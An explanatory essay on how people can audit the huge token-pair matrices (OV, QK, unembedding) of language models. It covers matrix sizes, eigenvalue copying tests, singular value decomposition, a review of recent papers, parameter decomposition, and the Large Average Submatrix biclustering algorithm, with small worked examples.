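# How people can review language-model matrices with billions of entries

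## What are these matrices, and what would it mean to audit one?

A language model is a computer program that predicts how a text continues. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain those predictions from the model's weights, the numbers it learns during training. Some of its methods produce a table with one row and one column for every unit of text that the model can read or write. Each cell contains a number for the effect of one unit on another. For GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019, one such table has about 2.5 billion cells. A person reading one cell a second without stopping would need about 80 years to finish it.

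Researchers compute these tables despite their size because the tables come from the weights alone. Running a model on sample texts shows how it behaves on those texts, but Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, point out that such findings may not hold for other inputs. A table has a cell for every pair of units, including pairs that no tester thought to try. That makes it attractive to anyone who wants to check a model before relying on it, provided someone can check the table.

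### Tokens, vectors and attention heads

The units are tokens, which can be words, parts of words or symbols. A model's vocabulary is the fixed list of its tokens. Tokens do not always match whole words. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of " Ralph", which is a single token with its leading space but splits into "R" and "alph" without it. A row in one of these tables may therefore belong to a fragment that means little by itself.

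The model looks up each token in an embedding matrix, W_E, to get a vector, which is a list of numbers (768 in the smallest GPT-2). Each layer of the model then adds its result to this vector, and researchers call the running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix, W_U, converts the vector into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and scales the results to add up to one, which gives the probability of each possible next token.

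The residual stream has the same width throughout the model, so a researcher can multiply a vector from the middle of the model by W_U, just as the model does with its final vector. The result scores every token by how strongly the vector promotes it as output. This method is called vocabulary projection, or the logit lens.

Two kinds of component add to the residual stream. Feed-forward blocks work on each position in the text separately. Attention heads move information from earlier positions to the current one. Elhage and colleagues showed that each head's operation has two separable parts. One determines which earlier tokens the head takes information from (which tokens it "attends" to), and the other determines how that information changes the output. Each part has its own token-pair matrix.

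### The OV matrix and the QK matrix

Suppose that a head attends to some token. The embedding turns that token into 768 numbers. The head multiplies them by a value matrix, W_V, which leaves 64 numbers, and then by an output matrix, W_O, which expands the 64 back to 768 for the residual stream. The unembedding turns those into one number per output token. All four steps are multiplications by fixed matrices, so one can carry them out for the whole vocabulary at once:

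OV matrix = W_U W_O W_V W_E = W_U W_OV W_E

Each column of this product belongs to an attended token and each row to an output token.

How strongly the head attends to a token depends also on the token at the current position, the destination. The head multiplies the destination's embedding by a query matrix, W_Q, and the earlier token's embedding by a key matrix, W_K. It then multiplies the two 64-number results together, number by number, and adds up the products. For all pairs at once:

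QK matrix = W_Eᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K W_E = W_Eᵀ W_QK W_E

Here the rows are destination tokens and the columns are the tokens they may attend to. GPT-2 divides each score by 8, the square root of the head's width, and applies softmax across the tokens in the text so far.

A made-up case shows how to read them. Take a vocabulary of five tokens and a head of width 2. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, give each attended token its own row, which is the easier layout for a reader, and in that layout the OV matrix might be:

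| Attended token | France | Paris | Japan | Tokyo | in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 2 | 4 | −1 | −2 | 0 |
| Paris | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Japan | −1 | −2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Tokyo | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| in | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The top row shows how the logits change when the head attends fully to "France". The logit of "Paris" rises by 4 and that of "France" by 2, while those of "Japan" and "Tokyo" fall. A rise of 4 multiplies the odds of "Paris" against "in" by about 55.

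In this example, the QK row for the destination "in" holds 3 for France and Japan, 1 for Paris and Tokyo, and 0 for "in", after the division. In a text where only "France" and "in" have appeared, softmax gives "France" 95% of the attention. Together the two rows describe a head that makes "Paris" more likely after "France … in". Elhage and colleagues call a triple like "France … in Paris" a skip-trigram. They found that, because the triples are stored in two separate tables, a head that raises both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". The QK matrix leaves out the output token, and the OV matrix leaves out the destination.

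In this layout, only numbers in the same row can be safely compared. Adding 10 to every number in the "France" row leaves the model's predictions unchanged, since softmax depends only on differences between logits. Kadav, Flores and colleagues (2026) used this property to compress models in *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization*. They subtracted one vector from every token's entry in the unembedding, which left the predictions intact but shifts every row of the OV matrix by its own constant. Two copies of a model can therefore behave identically but have different OV matrices, and a reviewer who ranks all the cells together without first centring each row is partly ranking arbitrary constants. Similarly, scores in the QK matrix are not comparable between destination tokens, and Elhage and colleagues saw no clearly right way to normalise them.

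Both formulas leave out token positions, biases (constants that a layer adds) and the rescaling that precedes each layer. For layers after the first, they also leave out what earlier layers added to the residual stream. Because of these omissions, the entries may not reflect the model's behaviour.

### How large they are

*Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) lists a GPT-2 configuration with 50,257 tokens and 12 layers of 12 heads each. Each token-pair matrix has 50,257 × 50,257 entries, or 2.53 billion. The 144 heads together have about 364 billion OV entries and the same number of QK entries. All of these entries come from a model with about 85 million weights in its attention and feed-forward layers.

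Vocabularies have grown since, and the number of cells in each matrix grows with the square of the vocabulary. Meta went from 32,000 tokens in Llama 2 to 202,048 in Llama 4, about six times as many tokens and forty times as many cells. Kadav and colleagues collected the sizes below from the models' official configurations, and OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives the same figure for gpt-oss.

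| Model | Vocabulary | Cells in one token-pair matrix |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 2.5 billion |
| gpt-oss | 201,088 | 40.4 billion |
| Qwen3.5 | 248,320 | 61.7 billion |
| Gemma 4 | 262,144 | 68.7 billion |

Some of these counts include reserved or padding entries, so a few rows may belong to no token that ever occurs in text.

Gemma 4 is a family of models with downloadable weights, the largest of which has 31 billion parameters (Google DeepMind, *Gemma 4 Technical Report*, 2026). That model's text decoder has 60 layers with 32 attention heads each, according to Raschka's *Gemma 4 Architecture and Benchmark Notes*. Groups of heads share their keys and values, but every head has its own query and output weights and therefore its own pair of matrices. Together, the 1,920 heads have about 132 trillion OV entries. At two bytes per entry, one head's OV matrix would take up 137 gigabytes.

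### Low rank: fewer numbers than cells

The cells of a token-pair matrix are not independent. In the five-token example, 25 cells come from 20 numbers. Each token has two numbers that describe what the head takes from it and two that describe how the head's result promotes it. "France" has 2 and −1 as an attended token, "Paris" has 2 and 0 as an output, and their cell is 2 × 2 + (−1) × 0 = 4. If the first number for "France" changes from 2 to 3, its row becomes 3, 6, −1, −2, 0. No change to the 20 numbers can alter the "France–Paris" cell without altering at least one other cell.

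A matrix that is the product of two thin ones in this way has low rank. For a GPT-2 head of width 64, each thin matrix has 50,257 × 64 entries, so about 6.4 million free numbers determine the product's 2.5 billion entries, or one for every 393 entries. The head's own value and output matrices contain only 98,304 weights. The rest of the information comes from the embedding and unembedding, which all the heads share.

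The individual columns of the thin matrices have no fixed meaning. Multiplying one thin matrix by any invertible 64 × 64 matrix and the other by its inverse can change every number in both while leaving their product the same. The cells of the large matrix refer to actual tokens, so people expand it even though they could read the thin matrices in about 74 days at one cell per second.

Because these matrices have low rank, Elhage and colleagues advise keeping them in factored form. Reversing the order of the factors then reduces the calculation of eigenvalues (a standard numerical summary of a matrix) from 50,000 × 50,000 to 64 × 64. This reversal is valid for eigenvalues but not for every summary. Their software applied a similar reordering to the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries, where it gives wrong answers. They later corrected the one diagram affected,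 a chart of how strongly heads in different layers feed into each other, and reported more such connections than they had first seen. With matrices this large, a reader sees only summaries, and it is hard to tell from a summary that the code that produced it has an error.

### Other tables of this size

Features and feed-forward neurons, like attention heads, can produce such tables. A feature is a direction in a model's internal activations that is meant to stand for one concept, and vocabulary projection turns each feature into a row of token scores. A set of 100,000 features on GPT-2's vocabulary would fill 5 billion cells. Dar and colleagues applied a similar method to feed-forward neurons, whose output weights are also directions in the residual stream. The smallest GPT-2 has 36,864 such neurons, so its full table of neurons by tokens has 1.85 billion cells. The same calculation for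 the largest Gemma 4 model gives 338 billion.

Dar and colleagues kept only the highest-scoring tokens for each vector, because it is "impractical for humans to read through a sorted list of 50K tokens". The need for a short list also influenced which table they computed. For some of the weights, an exact calculation requires a matrix that undoes the embedding. With the usual choice of matrix, a vector's top entries represented the whole vector poorly, so they used an approximation whose top entries were more representative.

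In a more unusual case, the token-pair tables are the model's own weights. *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (Im, Oh and colleagues, 2026) studies an attention-only model without an embedding. Each token enters as a vector with one position per vocabulary item, so every attention, value and output matrix has one row and one column per token. Each cell is a weight that training adjusts directly, with no low-rank bottleneck.

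Their theory says what those weights should contain early in training, in terms of statistics of the training text:

- The bigram matrix records how often one token directly follows another. Its entry for tokens i and j is P(i) × P(j given i) − P(i)/V, where P(i) is the frequency of i and V is the size of the vocabulary; the subtracted term makes each row sum to zero.
- The interchangeability matrix is the bigram matrix's transpose multiplied by the bigram matrix. An entry is large when two tokens are frequent and tend to follow the same words, as "he" and "she" do.
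- The context matrix records how often one token appears anywhere earlier in the text than another, averaged over positions, so that "pond" scores highly for "fish".

The output weights should start out proportional to the bigram matrix. The value weights should combine the context and bigram matrices, and the attention weights should draw on all three.

To test this, Im and colleagues trained a three-layer model on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and cut the vocabulary to the 3,000 most frequent words. That still leaves seven matrices of 9 million cells each. They compared learned with predicted weights by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two matrices are proportional. At a learning rate of 0.005, the similarity never fell below 0.998 in 100 passes through the data. At ten times that rate, it was at least 0.9 after 30 passes and above 0.7 after 100.

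The fit is impressive, given that the bound in their theorem, with these settings and the lower rate, covers only about the first five training steps. But a cosine of 0.7 means the formula accounts for roughly half the sum of the squared weights. The model was also still weak. Its loss had fallen from 8.00, equivalent to guessing evenly among 3,000 words, to 5.35, equivalent to guessing evenly among about 210. For Pythia-1.4B, an ordinary language model with feed-forward layers, they had to reconstruct token-by-token tables from its internal activations and weights. Those tables agreed closely with the theory early in training and then diverged from it, starting in the earlier layers.

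The cosine uses every cell, but the evidence that the matrices carry recognisable meaning is much more limited. Im and colleagues took the 30 highest-scoring tokens for each token, then printed nine of them for each of nine example tokens, such as "truck" and "balloon" for "red". They say they chose tokens "where the expected semantic relationships can be observed". A reader sees 81 words out of three matrices with 27 million cells, and cannot tell how many of the other rows would look as sensible or which words they left out of the nine lists.

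### What makes a review auditable

None of this is a fault in exploratory work, where the researcher is looking for something worth explaining. The researcher may follow any lead, stop at a good example and show it, and the result is a hypothesis. Elhage and colleagues describe their examples as a curated tour, note that some are slightly cherry-picked, and link to uncurated lists of the largest entries. They also compare their understanding of a one-layer model to understanding a large database. One knows what a query means, but there is "far too much there for one to hold the model in their head".

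In an audit, reviewers answer a question they fixed in advance about the whole matrix or a defined part of it, and they must report the answer whether or not it is welcome. A review of a token-pair matrix is auditable when it meets three requirements.

An audit should make claims that a second person can test and might find false, such as: "For at least 90% of the country names on this list, the capital is among the ten highest entries in the country's row." The claim has to specify the model, the head, the list and any centring of the rows, since each of these can change the result. "This head deals with geography" is too vague to check, because almost any list of tokens could count for or against it.

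The review must also state what it did not examine and what its summary does not explain. Someone who reads the top 30 entries in every row of a GPT-2 matrix has read 1.5 million entries, or 0.06% of the matrix. Random sampling lets a reviewer draw conclusions about the whole matrix from fewer rows. If a reviewer draws 300 rows at random and finds no exception to a claim, then with 95% confidence fewer than about 1% of all rows are exceptions, however large the vocabulary is. But the sample offers almost no protection against a single dangerous row, which has a 0.6% chance of being in it. If the review reports only "no problems found", readers can't tell that it gives good evidence against common exceptions but could easily have missed a rare one.

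The third demand is that two reviewers working separately from the same matrix and instructions reach the same conclusions more often than they would by chance. If they do not, the conclusions depend on who did the review. Two reviewers can also agree because the same misleading display led them to the same mistake, so agreement cannot replace a claim that someone can recompute from the weights.

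## How have researchers read these matrices so far?

### Reading the largest entries

The simplest way to read a token-pair matrix is to sort its entries and look at the largest. Elhage and colleagues did this for small models with one layer of attention heads and no feed-forward blocks. They picked an attended token and looked up its strongest destinations in a head's QK matrix and its strongest outputs in the OV matrix.

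Most heads use much of their capacity for copying. They attend to a token and make the same token more likely to appear again where it could plausibly come next. Some of the copying makes sense only to a reader who knows how the model splits words. For example, "Ralph" without a leading space is split into "R" and "alph", and certain heads respond to the "R" by attending to an earlier " Ralph" and predicting "alph". Other entries require general knowledge to interpret. One head links "Israel" and "K" to "nes", which looks like noise unless the reader knows that Israel's parliament is the Knesset. Elhage and colleagues suggest typing a puzzling triple into a search engine to see how it completes the phrase.

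Large entries also led them to mistakes in the models, which they call bugs. The wrong phrases "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", which come with "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", are an example. They compare the head to a function of three tokens that is the product of two simpler ones:

f(keep, in, mind) = f₁(keep, in) × f₂(keep, mind)

The product of the two correct phrases' strengths has four factors. The product of the two wrong phrases' strengths has the same four factors, so the two products are equal. If each correct phrase has strength 4, the strengths of the wrong ones must also multiply to 16, so they cannot both be weak. In a real head, this is only approximately true because of softmax. Elhage and colleagues saw such bugs often. They think the arrangement is probably a good tradeoff for the model overall, but they did not measure how much it reduces accuracy.

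A reviewer could easily miss these bugs because neither matrix looks wrong by itself. "Mind" and "bay" are sensible outputs for "keep", and "in" and "at" are sensible destinations, so the reviewer has to combine the two lists to see the error.

The absence of a large entry is also weak evidence that the model lacks an association. A head may have a weight of zero for some pair because another head already handles that pair, so a reviewer who reads one head at a time could miss the association. Elhage and colleagues found the search for large entries interesting but expected that better summaries exist. They were optimistic about methods that break a matrix into simpler parts, but had not found one that was clearly right.

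### What it would cost to read every row

If a person spent 17 seconds on each token, a list of 30 top tokens would take 8.5 minutes to study. An OV matrix in GPT-2 has 50,257 such lists, one for each attended token, so studying one matrix would take about 7,100 hours, or four years of full-time work. The OV matrices of all 144 heads would take about a million hours, and the QK matrices another million. For the largest Gemma 4 model, the OV matrices alone would take about 71 million hours.

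Even then, the reader would have seen only the top 30 entries of each row. They would miss patterns made up of many moderate entries, as well as the strongly negative entries, which mark the tokens that a head suppresses.

Random sampling takes far less time. At the same pace, reading 300 randomly chosen rows takes 42.5 hours per head, or about 6,100 hours for all of GPT-2's OV matrices. But finding a single rare, harmful row requires a summary that covers every row.

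### The eigenvalue test for copying

Elhage and colleagues most wanted to detect copying automatically, and used eigenvalues to do it. An eigenvector of an OV matrix is a weighted combination of tokens that, when the head attends to it, changes the logits of those same tokens in the same proportions. The eigenvalue is the scaling factor, and if it is positive, the combination promotes itself. An eigenvector usually has both positive and negative weights, so it tends to describe two groups, such as singular and plural words, with each group promoting its own members and suppressing the other's.

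The eigenvalues also add up to the sum of the matrix's diagonal, whose cells hold each token's effect on its own logit. If a head's tokens mostly raise their own logits, its eigenvalues must therefore have a positive sum. In a random matrix, positive and negative eigenvalues are about equally common, and many are complex numbers. Elhage and colleagues saw roughly this pattern in models with random weights. In their trained one-layer model, 10 of the 12 heads appeared to be copying by this measure, and reading the expanded matrices by eye gave the same impression.

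The test is quick to compute and has a sensible comparison with chance. But positive eigenvalues can arise in other ways. The made-up head that links "France" to "Paris" and "Japan" to "Tokyo" has two nonzero eigenvalues, 5 and 3. It would pass as a copying head, although "France" raises "Paris" by 4 and itself by only 2. A head that only raised "Paris" after "France" and "Tokyo" after "Japan" would have only zero eigenvalues, so the test would not detect what it does.

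A smaller example shows a worse failure:

| Attended token | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | 2 |
| B | −3 | 4 |

The diagonal adds up to 3 and the determinant is (−1 × 4) − (2 × −3) = 2. The eigenvalues have that sum and product, so they are 1 and 2. Both are positive, yet attending to A lowers A's logit, and the head favours B whatever it attends to.

The result also depends on constants that don't affect the model's predictions. Centring each row turns the table into −1.5 and 1.5 for A, and −3.5 and 3.5 for B. The eigenvalues become 2 and 0, though the head behaves exactly as before. Anyone who uses the test should therefore centre the rows first.

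Elhage and colleagues themselves gave the main warning, that a matrix with positive eigenvalues is "copying on average" and some tokens may still lower their own logits. They also tried counting how often a token raises its own probability more than any other token's, or is at least among the few it raises most. All these measures agreed, but the researchers considered none of them a complete definition of copying. In slightly larger models, they found heads that copy the gender, number or tense of nearby words rather than the tokens themselves.

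Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (July 2025) revisits this problem and defines copying by features. A copying head turns the feature "X is present in the text" into the feature "say(X)", which makes the model produce X. In a small model, the token embeddings are a reasonable stand-in for the earliest features, and the unembedding for the "say" features. The OV matrix then covers the part of the head where copying should appear, which should be roughly diagonal with positive eigenvalues. This explains why the token version of the test worked where it did. It also implies that in a larger model, where many features do not correspond to single tokens, a head could copy a great deal that its token-pair matrix does not show. The update is an informal note and reports no new measurements.

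Two other papers from the company take a similar approach. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) uses pairs of features to explain where a head attends. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents an interactive tool for inspecting individual heads.

### Singular value decomposition

Eigenvalues are useful mainly for the question of whether tokens promote themselves. Singular value decomposition is more general. It splits any matrix into a sum of simple pieces, ordered by size:

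M = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

For an OV matrix with one row per attended token, it works as follows:

1. Among all weighted mixes of attended tokens whose squared weights add up to one, find the mix that changes the logits most. Its weights form the vector u₁.
2. The resulting pattern of logit changes, scaled to length one, is v₁. The size of the change is the singular value s₁.
3. Multiply every weight in u₁ by every weight in v₁ and by s₁. This gives a full table, which is the first piece. Subtract it from the matrix.
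4. Repeat with what remains. A GPT-2 head has width 64, so nothing remains after 64 pieces at most.

Stopping early leaves the best possible approximation with that number of pieces, as measured by squared error.

The made-up head for countries and capitals has two pieces. The table gives their weights before scaling. Readers can rebuild a piece by multiplying an attended weight by an output weight and halving the result.

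| Token | Piece 1, attended | Piece 1, output | Piece 2, attended | Piece 2, output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Paris | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Japan | −3 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tokyo | −1 | −2 | 1 | 2 |
| in | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two pieces give the "France–Paris" cell its correct value, (3 × 2)/2 + (1 × 2)/2 = 4. Piece 1 separates the French names from the Japanese ones. In piece 2, every place name promotes all the place names, and promotes capitals twice as much as countries. The singular values are about 7.07 and 3.16. Their squares, 50 and 10, add up to the sum of all the squared entries, so piece 1 accounts for 83% of that total.

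Reading GPT-2's 144 heads this way takes about 5,200 hours instead of a million. The heads have 9,216 pieces in total. Each piece has two vectors, and each vector has a positive and a negative end. With one list per end, there are 36,864 lists to read, at 8.5 minutes each.

A reader can misinterpret these pieces in three ways. First, the signs are arbitrary. Reversing the sign of every weight in both of a piece's vectors leaves the piece unchanged, so "France" and "Paris" could equally well be at the negative end. A reader who prints only the highest weights sees one end, and the software's choice of sign determines which. Second, pieces with equal singular values aren't unique. If the two values above were equal, a French piece and a Japanese piece would be just as valid as the two in the table. If the values are nearly equal, a small change to the matrix can mix the pieces, and a name that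 someone gave to one of them may no longer fit. Third, the pieces are ordered by size, so a reviewer who stops after the first few has read the largest effects but may have missed the dangerous ones.

### Reading a model's output layer

In *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, Miyashita (2026) applied singular value decomposition to the unembedding matrices of three models: gpt-oss-120b, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 1.5B. Each matrix has one row per token and one column per dimension of the residual stream, which comes to 579 million entries for gpt-oss-120b. The calculation takes five lines of code and does not involve running the model. Miyashita then took the 20 tokens with the highest weights in each of the first 30 singular vectors.

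Many of the lists look orderly. One from gpt-oss contains capitalised words from technical specifications, such as "INTERNAL", "VALID" and "REQUIRED", and another contains programming terms such as "Arguments" and "Dependencies". Several of Gemma's leading lists consist of English words with the long s used in books printed before the nineteenth century. Other readings are unconvincing. Miyashita sees a shared theme of authority, legitimacy and their subversion in a list that combines "auditor" with "evangel", "imperson", "vamp" and "sabot", but it is hard to think of a list that would rule out such a theme.

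To measure how well a list holds together, Miyashita defines a Vocabulary Cluster Score. It is the average cosine similarity between the unembedding rows of the listed tokens:

VCS = 2 / (k(k − 1)) × Σ cos(w_a, w_b), summed over all pairs a < b

With k = 20, each vector's tokens form 190 pairs. The average score over 30 vectors is 0.14 for gpt-oss, 0.25 for Qwen and 0.39 for Gemma, and Gemma's highest score is 0.88. The summary gives Qwen's highest score as 0.64, but the text lists vectors with 0.66. The leading gpt-oss vector scores 0.30 in the text but 0.41 in the appendix, which lists 15 tokens per vector.

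More seriously, Miyashita reports no random baseline, so readers can't tell whether 0.14 or 0.39 is high. The tokens on a list were chosen because they lie far along the same direction, and that alone makes their rows somewhat similar. For any two tokens on the list, the similarity includes a positive term proportional to the square of the singular value. Leading vectors should therefore tend to score higher than later ones even if the lists are meaningless, yet Miyashita presents this pattern as a finding. A fair comparison would put scrambled versions of the same matrix through the same steps. Miyashita also takes a low score as a sign of unstable output, but did not run the models to check.

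The paper calls for this analysis to become a standard safety check before release, alongside existing tests. Its evidence comes from Qwen, where several lists contain words that Miyashita judged unfit to print. They occur in both the base model and the version trained to follow instructions, so the later training had not removed them. Since the weights are public, anyone can repeat the calculation. But the paper gives no rule for which words count as concerning, and a second reviewer would have to ask the author for the lists to know whether they had reached the same verdict.

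The clean result for Gemma is even weaker as audit evidence. It covers only one end of 30 of the 2,304 singular vectors, and at most 600 of the 256,000 tokens. Reading the whole vocabulary is an easier way to find offensive words in it. Miyashita cites a developer who estimates that reading 100,000 tokens, at ten per second, takes about half a day. The decomposition might help reviewers decide which tokens to examine more closely, a more modest use that Miyashita also proposes.

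A second score in the paper does cover every token. It is meant to find glitch tokens, which make a model behave erratically, usually because they hardly occurred in its training text. For each token, the score multiplies the absolute weight on every singular vector by that vector's singular value and adds up the results. It flags tokens whose total is more than two standard deviations below the mean. In gpt-oss it flagged 9,819 tokens, including one that users had already reported as a glitch. In Gemma it flagged 2.17% of tokens, close to the roughly 2.3% that would lie that far below the mean in any bell-shaped distribution. Most of Gemma's lowest scorers were single characters, control codes and duplicate entries. Miyashita did not test the score against lists of known glitch tokens, so its error rate is unknown.

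### Comparisons with chance

Two other papers from 2026 include the kind of comparison that Miyashita's lacks, though neither of them reads a token-pair matrix.

Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Concepts*, studied CLIP, a model that places images and captions in one shared space. They decomposed the combined value and output weights of each attention head in the last four layers of its image encoder, which gave 4,096 pieces in total. To name a piece, they described its output vector as a sum of a few concepts from a fixed dictionary. Their algorithm added one concept at a time, prioritising concepts that accounted for the unexplained part of the vector and also resembled those already chosen. The concepts for one vector were "pink red", "red telephone", "scarlet reds" and similar phrases.

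A language model then rated how coherent each set of concepts was. These ratings are partly circular, because the algorithm had chosen the concepts for their resemblance to each other. The main paper compares the ratings for different ways of choosing the concepts, but it does not show, for comparison, how the procedure would name a random vector.

The edits are better evidence. Gentile and colleagues tested a model on bird photographs with often misleading backgrounds, such as a land bird in front of water. When they removed the pieces whose names referred to backgrounds, accuracy rose from 73.5% to 82.7% overall, and from 47.9% to 70.6% on the hardest group of photographs. Removing the same number of pieces at random lowered both figures slightly. The names therefore reflected something real about what those pieces do. Trying to suppress violent and sexual content in the same way achieved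 much less. Given an unsafe caption, the model found the matching safe image 29.5% of the time, up from 29.3%.

Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, measured how strongly the components of GPT-2 could feed into one another. For a component that writes to the residual stream through a matrix W and another that reads from it through a matrix R, the score is

C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖)

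where the bars stand for the Frobenius norm. If the directions were random, the average of C² would be exactly 1/768, one over the width of the residual stream. This gives every one of the 630 million possible connections an exact chance level.

That baseline was far too easy to beat. Among connections between attention heads, 47% scored at least two standard deviations above chance, compared with the 2 or 3% expected from random weights. Training changes nearly everything about a model's weights, so a difference from randomness is weak evidence that a particular connection is special. Wang so compared each connection with others of the same type that span the same number of layers, then used a procedure from genomics to limit the expected share of false positives to 5%. This left 1,051 of the 28,512 possible connections between heads.

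The remaining connections place the heads in five groups, and one group of 30 contains all the heads known to continue a repeated sequence. When Wang froze the output of those 30 heads, GPT-2 lost 94.7% of its ability to copy from earlier in the text, compared with 1.9% for random sets of the same size. The stricter test misses strong connections that most pairs of heads share, because it treats them as normal. The map shows which connections the weights allow, but Wang notes that it does not show which ones the model uses on a given text. It also gives only one number per connection, with no information about the tokens involved, so a reviewer can use it to find a head but still has to read that head's matrices.

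### Splitting the weights into smaller parts

Another approach is to replace the matrices with something smaller. Researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire and elsewhere trained a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters, then split its weights into simple parts (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*). Each part is the product of two vectors, as in a singular value decomposition, but the parts need not be perpendicular to one another, and a matrix can have more of them than it has rows or columns.

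Training finds the parts by trial and error. They must add up to the original weights, apart from a small remainder. A second network predicts which parts the model needs at each position in a text, and training penalises this network for naming too many. Training also removes various combinations of the parts predicted to be unneeded, including combinations chosen to change the model's output as much as possible, and checks that the output stays the same.

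Braun and colleagues allowed 38,912 parts for the model's 24 weight matrices, but only 9,972 ended up active. The model needs about 205 of those at any one position. At 8.5 minutes each, one person could study all the active parts in about 1,400 hours, less than a working year. Studying the OV matrices of the model's 24 heads would take about 171,000 hours.

The parts can also be easier to understand than whole heads. The second attention layer has 15 active query parts and 48 active key parts, so a reader has 720 combinations to consider when working out what attends to what. The strength of each combination varies by head and by distance in the text. One query part responds to forms of "to be" and one key part to "it". Together they detect phrases such as "it is", but they also connect a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. A reader can see and describe this flaw, much like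 "keep … in bay". Goodfire's *Paper Summary* also reports a successful edit, in which changing the part that recognises the eyes of an emoticon made the model complete every emoticon as a shocked face.

Much remains unread. The decomposition leaves out the embedding and unembedding, which hold more than half of the model's parameters and connect the rest of the model to tokens. The 9,972 parts also interact, and they form about 50 million pairs.

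The parts that the method marks as needed also don't fully account for the model. With only those parts running, the model predicts text about as well as it did after 8 to 12% of its training. When Braun and colleagues searched longer for damaging combinations of the other parts, they found some that changed the model's output drastically.

The parts also depend on sample texts. Braun and colleagues used text to train the decomposition and worked out what each part does largely by looking at the passages where the model needs it. If a rare phrase was missing from the sample, a part that matters only for that phrase could be mislabeled or might never appear as a separate part. The full token-pair matrix still has a cell for that phrase, but a person would have to find it among 2.5 billion others.

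## Can biclustering find the blocks that matter?

Biologists had tables too large to read long before interpretability researchers did. A gene-expression table usually has one row per gene and one column per tissue sample, and each entry records how active that gene is in that sample. Biologists look for genes that are unusually active together in some of the samples, because those samples may share a disease subtype or those genes may work together. Biclustering is the search for such a set of rows and the matching set of columns at the same time. The entries where they cross form a block, or bicluster, though its rows and columns may be far apart in the table.

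In an OV matrix, a block would be a set of attended tokens that promote the same set of outputs, such as French place names that promote other French place names. A reviewer with a list of the strongest blocks could read the tokens in each one instead of all 50,257 rows.

### Why grouping the rows misses a block

Ordinary clustering groups rows that are similar across all the columns. Oghabian, Kilpinen and colleagues (2014) point out in *Biclustering Methods* that this approach can miss genes that act together in only some of the samples.

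A large vocabulary makes this much worse. Suppose that 100 attended tokens all raise the same 100 outputs by one standard deviation, and that the rest of the matrix is independent noise. Any two of these rows share a pattern in only 100 of their 50,257 columns, so their correlation is about 0.002. Two rows of pure noise typically have a correlation of about 0.0045, positive or negative, so an algorithm that compares whole rows would miss the group. Yet the block's average of one standard deviation is nearly twice the highest average expected in any 100 × 100 block of a same-sized matrix of pure noise.

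Clustering also assigns every row to exactly one group. Shabalin, Weigman and colleagues (2009), in *Finding Large Average Submatrices in High Dimensional Data*, note that a gene can play a role in several biological pathways, and that biclusters can overlap to reflect this. Blocks of tokens need to overlap too, since "Paris" might belong to one block with French cities and to another with capitals.

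Singular value decomposition doesn't reliably find blocks either. Sun and Nobel (2010), in *On the maximal size of Large-Average and ANOVA-fit Submatrices*, considered a block hidden in independent noise. Such a block can be far too strong to be chance and still not show up in the leading singular vectors if its sides are short compared with the square root of the matrix's side (224 for GPT-2). In a GPT-2 head, the 64 pieces of the decomposition together contain every block, but a single block may be spread thinly over many of them.

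### The Large Average Submatrix algorithm

Shabalin and colleagues' algorithm, called LAS for short, looks for blocks with a high average. For a block of k rows and l columns, it works as follows:

1. Pick l columns at random.
2. Add up each row over those columns, and keep the k rows with the largest sums.
3. Add up each column over those rows, and keep the l columns with the largest sums.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until neither set changes.

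The average never falls from one step to the next, so the search must eventually stop. The full algorithm starts with random values of k and l and later adjusts them.

In the made-up head for countries and capitals, suppose k = l = 2 and the search starts with the outputs "Paris" and "in". The row sums are 4 for "France", 2 for "Paris", −2 for "Japan" and 0 for the other two, so the search keeps the rows "France" and "Paris". Over those two rows, the largest column sums are 6 for "Paris" and 3 for "France", so it keeps those columns. Another round changes nothing, and the final block contains 2, 4, 1 and 2, which average 2.25.

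Starting with "Japan" and "in" leads instead to an equally strong block of Japanese names. Biclustering therefore separates the two groups that a person would probably name, which the singular value decomposition mixed together in both of its pieces. But because the result depends on the starting columns, Shabalin and colleagues run the search 1,000 times and keep the block with the highest score:

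S = −log[C(m,k) × C(n,l) × Φ(−τ√(kl))]

Here m and n are the numbers of rows and columns in the whole table, and τ is the block's average, measured in standard deviations. In a table of independent normal noise, Φ(−τ√(kl)) is the probability that one particular block has an average of at least τ. C(m,k) is the number of ways to choose the block's k rows, and C(n,l) is the number of ways to choose its l columns. Multiplying by both accounts for all the blocks of that shape that the search could have picked. The product is an upper limit on the probability that noise contains any block of that shape with an average this high, so a score of 10 means a probability of at most 1 in 22,000. The formula doesn't account for trying many different shapes, but correcting for this would lower a block's score by only about 22 in a GPT-2 matrix.

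After finding a block, LAS subtracts the block's average from each of its cells and searches again. It stops when the scores fall below a threshold or when it has found as many blocks as the user wants. To find blocks of strongly negative cells, the user reverses all the signs and runs LAS again.

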